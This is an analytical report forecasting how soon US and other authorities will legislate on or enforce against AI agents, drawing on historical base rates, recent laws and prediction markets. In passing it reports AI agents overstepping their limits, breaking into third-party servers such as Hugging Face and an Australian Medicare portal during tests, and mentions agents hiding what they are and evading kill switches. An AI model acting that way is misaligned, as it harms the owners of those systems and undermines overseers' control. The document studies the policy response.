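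Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. The 1986 Act punishes reckless damage, but only where the intruder meant to get in without permission. A company that keeps testing after several such escapes knows the risk better than it did in June, but knowing the risk of unauthorized access is not the same as intending it.

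Negligence is a better fit, because a victim would only have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a model with a tiger whose owner left the cage unlocked, though he was not sure the comparison was fair. On 2 December, Rossini (2026) argued in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that there were still important gaps in liability, above all for the companies that develop the models.

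### Officials' positions

Kash Patel, the FBI director, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes. He did not think it should punish people who lawfully made something that a criminal later altered. Neither description fits a laboratory whose own test went wrong. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law. An earlier White House executive order cited the 1986 Act, but it tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers.

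Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry into the break-ins. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, are sponsoring a bill, which Congress has not passed. Having sponsors from both parties improves its chances, but few bills become law.

The FTC has held since at least 2024 that AI has no exemption from existing law. In August 2025, seven months after Operator's release, it sued Air AI, a company that sold software for holding sales calls. The FTC alleged that the company had deceived customers about refunds and about how much they could earn with the software. The case should not count as the first enforcement against AI agents, because it concerned how Air AI sold its software and not anything its agents did on a call. The FTC's early bulk email cases also targeted fraud and not the email itself, but they counted as enforcement because the defendants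 had sent the emails. Counting the Air AI case would make the legal response look faster than it has been.

The most serious known incident involving a government occurred in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government could not respond during those three months, just as officials could not respond during the longer silence over rent-setting software.

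The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A research exemption may prevent the Commission from investigating. The AI Act does not apply to testing a model before it goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that these were laboratory tests, and the Commission could answer that a test is no longer in the laboratory once it reaches a stranger's server. The Act defines real-world testing as something a company does on purpose outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape does not clearly support either argument. Even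 if the Commission does investigate, that would not yet count as enforcement, for the same reason that the FTC's October 2026 inquiry into airline fares did not.

### Rules written for AI

California's AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, is the closest thing to a statute on agents. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, 343 days after Operator's release.

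AB 316 removes one defense but does not make anyone liable. If a hotel chain's booking agent cancels a wedding party's rooms, for example, the chain cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided to do it. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the couple entered the wrong date. The law would not have changed *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because Perplexity blamed the shopper and not the software.

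The statute covers all AI and does not mention agents, but it still seems right to count it as a specific rule, because the excuse it removes is useful only when software has done something nobody told it to do. The Market Access Rule counted as a specific rule for high-frequency trading on similar grounds, although it does not name that practice either. A stricter reader would say that the United States has no specific rule for agents.

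Singapore's government published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, one day short of a year after Operator's release. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can access, keep named people responsible, test and monitor agents, and tell users what they are dealing with. The framework is voluntary, so it is not a specific rule, but legislators elsewhere copy texts of this kind.

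Three American states have laws for companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028.

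These laws are about dangerous models and deal with agents mainly when an agent is one of the dangers. Under California's definition, a developer's loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can also be reportable if it shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified. It became public because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

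### Laws that legislators postponed

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad American statute on AI in May 2024, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, so it would have covered an agent that screened tenants. Polis asked legislators to improve the law when he signed it, and in August 2025 they postponed its start by five months. The narrower law that replaced it in May 2026 is mostly about giving people notice and reasons, and is due to start in January 2027.

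The European Union also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect eight months later. The same law delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

| Law | Signed or adopted | Original start | Start as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
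| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027, in a rewritten form |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| California's AB 316 | October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |

The two delayed laws regulate how companies run their systems and require preparation, including technical standards in Europe. AB 316 imposes no requirements on a company until someone sues it, so there was little to prepare for, and SB 53 mostly requires a handful of very large developers to publish and report information. Companies also had more to gain from delaying the two laws that were delayed. The frontier laws in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect, so it is unknown whether they will be delayed.

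### The five dates

| Event | Date | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 23 January 2025, OpenAI's Operator | November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" |
| Trigger event | July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in | None |
| First enforcement | None by 5 December 2026 | August 2025, the FTC against Air AI, if false claims about agents count |
| First specific rule | AB 316, signed 13 October 2025, in force 1 January 2026 | None, if the rule must name agents |
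| First specific statute | The same law | None, on the same condition |

There has been no enforcement yet, 22 months after adoption and between four and five months after the trigger event. If AB 316 counts as a specific statute, the lag from adoption was nearly nine months to signature and just over eleven months to the date it took effect. On the stricter reading, there is still no specific statute after 22 months. The break-ins cannot explain AB 316, because Newsom signed it nine months before OpenAI disclosed them.

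## What the past predicts for AI agents

If AI agents are similar enough to the thirteen older practices, those practices give a rough estimate of how soon American legislators will write a statute for agents and how soon officials will first act against a company over an agent.

### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to forecast. A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as who supports a bill and who would pay for it. One who takes the outside view first looks at how similar cases turned out, then considers the details.

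Kahneman liked to illustrate the difference with a failure of his own. In the 1970s he joined a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. Its members guessed they would need about two years, but the book took eight. After they had guessed, Kahneman asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar groups had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this when he made his own guess, which was much like everyone else's.

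The groups that never finished were an important part of the expert's answer, and a forecast for AI agents likewise has to include the practices that still have no statute. Adjustments for the details of a case should usually be modest, because the people working on it nearly always think it is special.

### From the survival curve to a forecast

Let $S(t)$ be the height of the survival curve, the estimated share of practices still without a given legal response *t* years after adoption. If a practice has gone *t* years without the response, the chance that it gets one within the next *n* years is

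$$P = 1 - \frac{S(t+n)}{S(t)}.$$

Dividing by $S(t)$ removes the practices that got their response sooner, since agents are already known not to be among them. Counting from OpenAI's release of Operator in January 2025, agents are 1.9 years old now and will be 3.9 years old on 31 December 2028. Three events could happen by that date:

- **Federal statute:** Congress enacts a law that names or defines AI agents and creates a binding requirement for them.
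- **Any American statute:** Congress or a state legislature enacts such a law.
- **Enforcement:** an American public authority takes official action against a company for something its agent did.

The wording of the first two comes partly from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a question about AI law in general. To count for that question, a law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements. Executive orders, research funding, study committees and definitions alone did not count.

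| Event by the end of 2028 | *S*(1.9) | *S*(3.9) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Any American statute | 1.00 | 0.85 | 15% |
| Enforcement | 1.00 | 0.83 | 17% |

The zero is a result of having so few practices in the table. Congress's fastest statute, on automated calls, came about four years after adoption, and the window for agents ends a few weeks before that point. A cruder method is to assume a constant rate. Congress passed four statutes in about 300 years of combined observation of the thirteen practices, or 1.3% a year for each practice. At that rate, the chance of a statute on agents in the next 2.1 years is about 3%.

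The start date also matters more than it should. Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" was placing orders on Amazon by November 2024, and counting from then brings year four inside the window. The chance of a federal statute rises from 0% to 8%, and that of any American statute from 15% to 23%. The chance of enforcement falls, because agents are then slightly over two years old and have already outlasted bulk email, which drew its first enforcement action after two years:

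$$P = 1 - \frac{0.83}{0.92} \approx 9\%.$$

Even if the dates were certain, thirteen cases would give a wide margin of error: the 95% interval around the 15% estimate runs from nearly zero to about 35%. Over a longer period, the estimates rise and differ more from one another. By the end of 2035, counting from Operator's launch, the estimated chances are 15% for a federal statute, 23% for any American statute and 52% for enforcement.

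### How the reference class changes the answer

The earlier comparison of fast and slow cases suggests using narrower reference classes. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is measured from January 2025 and the second from November 2024. The last row is instead measured from the trigger event, which for agents is OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that one of its systems had broken into Hugging Face.

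| Reference class | Federal statute | Any American statute | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All practices | 0% or 8% | 15% or 23% | 17% or 9% |
| The people harmed knew at the time | 0% or 25% | 50% or 75% | 67% or 50% |
| The people harmed did not know | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Practices with a clear trigger event | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The table's predictions for enforcement range from impossible to certain. The last row rests on only three practices, so its 100% is very weak evidence. The two middle rows are more useful, and agents can fit either one, depending on who is harmed. Amazon soon noticed Perplexity's shopping agent, but a shopper whose agent regularly picks a slightly more expensive product may never find out.

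Visible harms deserve more weight in predicting enforcement and state statutes, because one visible case is enough to prompt either. A regulator can bring its first action over a break-in while knowing nothing about the overcharged shoppers. That does not necessarily mean the law will reach the hidden harms any sooner.

### Reasons to expect a faster response

More than half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the two senators competing to lead the new Senate majority, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, both promise AI legislation. Van Hollen's plan includes independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris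 Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). It would also prohibit self-improvement that could let agents evade controls such as kill switches, which comes close to a rule for agents. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" and suggested a select committee on AI.

Schumer had a similar opportunity in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and he led the Senate majority. He held a series of meetings on AI, and Hickok and Rotenberg criticize him for holding many of them behind closed doors. The meetings led to a roadmap in 2024 but no statute regulating AI. The exit poll is also ambiguous because it asked about AI and data centres together. A voter worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one worried about rogue agents, and Congress could address electricity bills without doing anything about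 agents.

Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission already have power over unfair and deceptive practices, so they could act against agents without waiting for Congress. The older cases give little evidence that such powers lead to a faster response, because the law responded no sooner in supervised industries than in others. Still, these powers should help once officials have noticed a problem.

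Legislators also have more drafts than usual to work from. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026. Existing drafts sped up the response to the flash crash and the passage of the 1938 drug safety act. Having a law to amend speeds up the response less reliably. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 but didn't amend it to let borrowers see their credit scores until 2003.

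State laws could push Congress to act, because companies that face fifty different rulebooks may accept a federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would override state AI laws for three years. Congress did something similar with email in 2003, when it passed a mild national law that overrode California's spam ban. But the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In March 2026, users of the play-money forecasting site Manifold gave a federal override a 24% chance of becoming law by 3 January 2027 (*Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*).

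### Reasons to expect a slower one

The best-supported historical explanation for delay is that some harms are hard to trace. Legal systems responded about eight years sooner when victims knew of the harm than when they did not. An agent can also hide what it is, as Amazon accuses Perplexity's agent of doing. However, agents often leave detailed logs on their developers' servers. These logs could help prosecutors, as the airlines' shared database did with fare signalling, but only if officials can get them.

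Unclear intent will delay cases that require proof of intent much more than others. When an agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to enter, prosecutors have no witness like the programmer who testified against the spoofer Michael Coscia. Enforcement against agents will therefore probably start with consumer protection law and other laws that, like the Market Access Rule, do not require proof of intent.

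Federal reluctance mostly affects the prospects for a federal statute. On 3 August, the law firm Steptoe's (2026) list of selected AI bills in Congress showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that this might not happen quickly.

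Any federal statute enacted by the end of 2028 needs either President Trump's consent or the votes of many Republicans to override his veto. Trump, whom Schumer has criticised for dismissing concerns about AI safety, remains in office until 20 January 2029. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold at most 56 seats in the new Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators if all vote, including at least eleven Republicans, and two-thirds of the House as well.

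Cross-border operation could slow or speed up the legal response to AI agents. An American company's agent can cause harm in Australia while the evidence is in the United States, where an Australian regulator may struggle to obtain it. But harm that crosses borders can also lead a higher level of government to legislate. Congress passed the 1991 federal act on automated calls partly because state laws could not reach callers in other states. No legislature is above Congress, however, so harm that crosses national borders leads to negotiations between countries rather than statutes.

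### Do agents change too fast for the comparison?

Older practices may be a poor guide because they changed slowly, while an agent can be out of date before a committee finishes its hearings. A rough measure of this is the number of model generations that pass before the law responds. A generation here means a doubling in the length of task that agents can complete, since companies choose version numbers partly for marketing.

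In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Capability therefore at least tripled in a year, which makes a generation 7.6 months or less:

$$\frac{12}{\log_2 3} \approx 7.6.$$

| Legal process | Length | Generations | Growth in task length |
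|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, from release | 4 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| The SEC's Market Access Rule, from proposal to adoption | 9 months | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 months | 5.3 | 39 times |
| Average American rule in the GAO sample | 4.3 years | 6.8 | About 110 times |

These counts are probably low. By late 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, well beyond the hour and a half that a tripling from half an hour would give. The measures are not identical, but progress seems to have sped up. The calculation gives 36 generations over the 23-year median for a statute, but nobody can extend the trend that far.

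Drafting an ordinary federal rule therefore takes about as long as seven generations of agents. Whether that matters depends on what the rule covers. Regulation B's requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit survived the change from cardboard scorecards to machine learning because it concerns what applicants must be told. A rule that defines an agent by the number of steps it can take, or by the website controls it uses, would become outdated much sooner. Legislators can also change a proposed law before passing it, as the EU's did when they added the chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act.

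AI agents change quickly, which is a good reason to doubt that a law will fit them when it arrives, but a weaker reason to doubt the forecast of when it will arrive. Among the thirteen practices, legal responses did not tend to take longer when a practice spread faster. But none of those practices changed as fast as agents do, so applying this pattern to agents goes beyond the evidence.

The measured response time also depends on what counts as the same practice. If the agents of 2028 differ enough from Operator to deserve a new adoption date, the count of years restarts, and agents will always appear to be in their first few years.

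### Two attempts to model the lag

Kim's model of the AI Act, whose midpoint formula keeps a law's start apart from its rollout, also attempts to say what delay costs. Kim draws one S-shaped curve for the spread of the technology, *A*(*t*), and another for legal coverage, *I*(*t*). The "social burden" is the area between them over fifteen years:

$$H = \int_0^{15} \max\big(A(t) - I(t),\,0\big)\,dt.$$

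The technology curve's steepness is based on the doubling time of the computing power used to train AI models, about six months. The curve reaches its halfway point a year after release. With the AI Act's dates, legislating a year earlier reduces *H* by 64%, while shortening the rollout from two years to one reduces it by 30%. Kim concludes that governments should act early, with guidelines if necessary, rather than wait for a perfect law.

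The two-to-one advantage of legislating a year earlier over halving the rollout depends on a two-year rollout. The Act's rollout will now take four years, which makes the two changes about equally effective. Legislating a year earlier reduces *H* by 38%, and halving the rollout reduces it by 40%. The effects are similar because halving a four-year rollout moves its midpoint a year earlier, as legislating a year earlier does.

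The percentages also do not measure harm in the ordinary sense. The model treats all uncovered use as equally bad and all covered use as harmless, and it assumes that growth in computing power translates directly into effects on society. Kim calibrated the model on one law and cautions that the figures illustrate a trend and are not predictions. The midpoint formula is still the model's most useful part for agents. If Congress passed a statute at the end of 2028 and it took two years to roll out, the halfway point of the rollout would come around the start of 2030, nearly five years after Operator.

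*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on robots that run on general AI models, divides the delay in government response into three lags that agencies could measure separately. Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see where firms use the robots and what changes as a result. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time until support reaches the affected workers or regions. These lags can overlap. Because a government can respond quickly to everything it sees while seeing very little, the paper pairs each lag with a measure of coverage, such as the share of robots that firms have to report.

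It counts the opening of a formal regulatory or competition review as a substantive response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. By that definition, a formal European investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic would end the institutional lag for agents, although the investigation would not count as first enforcement in this report. A forecaster who used this broader definition should expect shorter lags.

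The paper's example of a faster procedure is a warehouse where robots carry goods. The operator would report the hours that robots and workers spend on each kind of task. A review would start automatically if the robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. These thresholds are illustrative and untested. Records would be easier to keep for AI agents than for a warehouse, because agents are software. The procedure would shorten the wait between a signal and a review, but it needs a law requiring the reports, and passing that law would take the usual time.

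### What forecasters expect

Forecasting platforms ask people to estimate the chance of an event and then record what happened. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if the event occurs, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Several questions found on these platforms concern federal AI law, but none concerns a statute on AI agents alone.

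In January 2025, a group of 25 forecasters put the chance that the US would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 at 65%, according to Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*. By September the estimate was 5%, according to a list in Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). RAND's forecasters finally estimated 1%, and no qualifying law passed.

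A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The January forecast did worse, at 0.42. RAND's final forecast scored 0.0001, but it takes little skill to predict shortly before a deadline that Congress will not pass a major law in time. The questions all concern the same year and nearly the same event, so they amount to one test, in which early forecasts overestimated the chance that Congress would act.

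Forecasts for 2026 started lower. In March, traders on Kalshi put the chance of an AI law by 1 January 2027 at 32%, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. A restriction on agents would qualify, because the market's rules count a law that prevents language models from "performing actions on the web". Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21% in July among 820 forecasters. That question is easier to satisfy because an executive order also counts.

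Some of these numbers are unreliable, including Polymarket's price for a federal AI safety bill before 2027. The price was 30% on 11 May (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*), 13% on 30 May (Miller 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*) and 9% in early June (ClearMarket, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*). Three weeks passing should have lowered a 30% chance only to about 28%. News may explain some of the remaining drop, but on 11 May the market had only about $1,900 available to trade against and no trades in the previous day, so one or two people could have moved the price.

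These readings are all months old and predate the November elections. The market prices also predate the July break-ins. The question with a deadline closest to the end of 2028, from the September 2025 Metaculus list, is whether the United States will adopt a law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Forecasters gave it 35%. A statute on agents would be narrower, but the forecast predates much of what has since raised the pressure on Congress.

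### Adjusted estimates

For the federal statute, the inside view can start from that 35%. Leaving out executive orders and agency rules should lower it, while the elections and the break-ins should raise it, so 40% is a fair guess for any binding federal AI law by the end of 2028. The chance that such a law names agents and sets a requirement for them is perhaps 40%, given that Van Hollen's plan already mentions them. Multiplying the two gives 16%. The outside view gives between 0% and 8%, and the forecasters' mistake in early 2025 is a reason to take it seriously. An estimate of 12% gives somewhat more weight to the inside view because the recent events are unusual.

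| Event by the end of 2028 | Base rate from all practices | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statute naming agents | 0% to 8% | 12% |
| Any American statute naming agents | 15% to 23% | 75% |
| First enforcement by an American authority | 9% to 17% | 65% |

The other two estimates are far above their base rates, which is normally a warning sign. Most of the difference comes from comparing agents with past cases of visible harm, where the figures were 50% to 75%. State legislatures also have momentum that was mostly missing in the older cases. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on advanced AI models, and several states banned surveillance pricing within a single year. Both estimates should be much lower if the typical harm from agents will be hidden.

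The figure for enforcement is lower because officials need a case where they can show both what the agent did and why the company is responsible. Dozens of state attorneys general could bring such a case, but most of the known break-ins happened during tests, where intent is hardest to prove.

The estimates should also change as time passes. If Congress had passed nothing by the end of 2027, a 12% chance over the whole period would fall to about 6%, assuming a constant rate. But Congress tends to pass many of its laws in the last months of its two-year term, and the next term ends in January 2029, so about 8% would be more reasonable.
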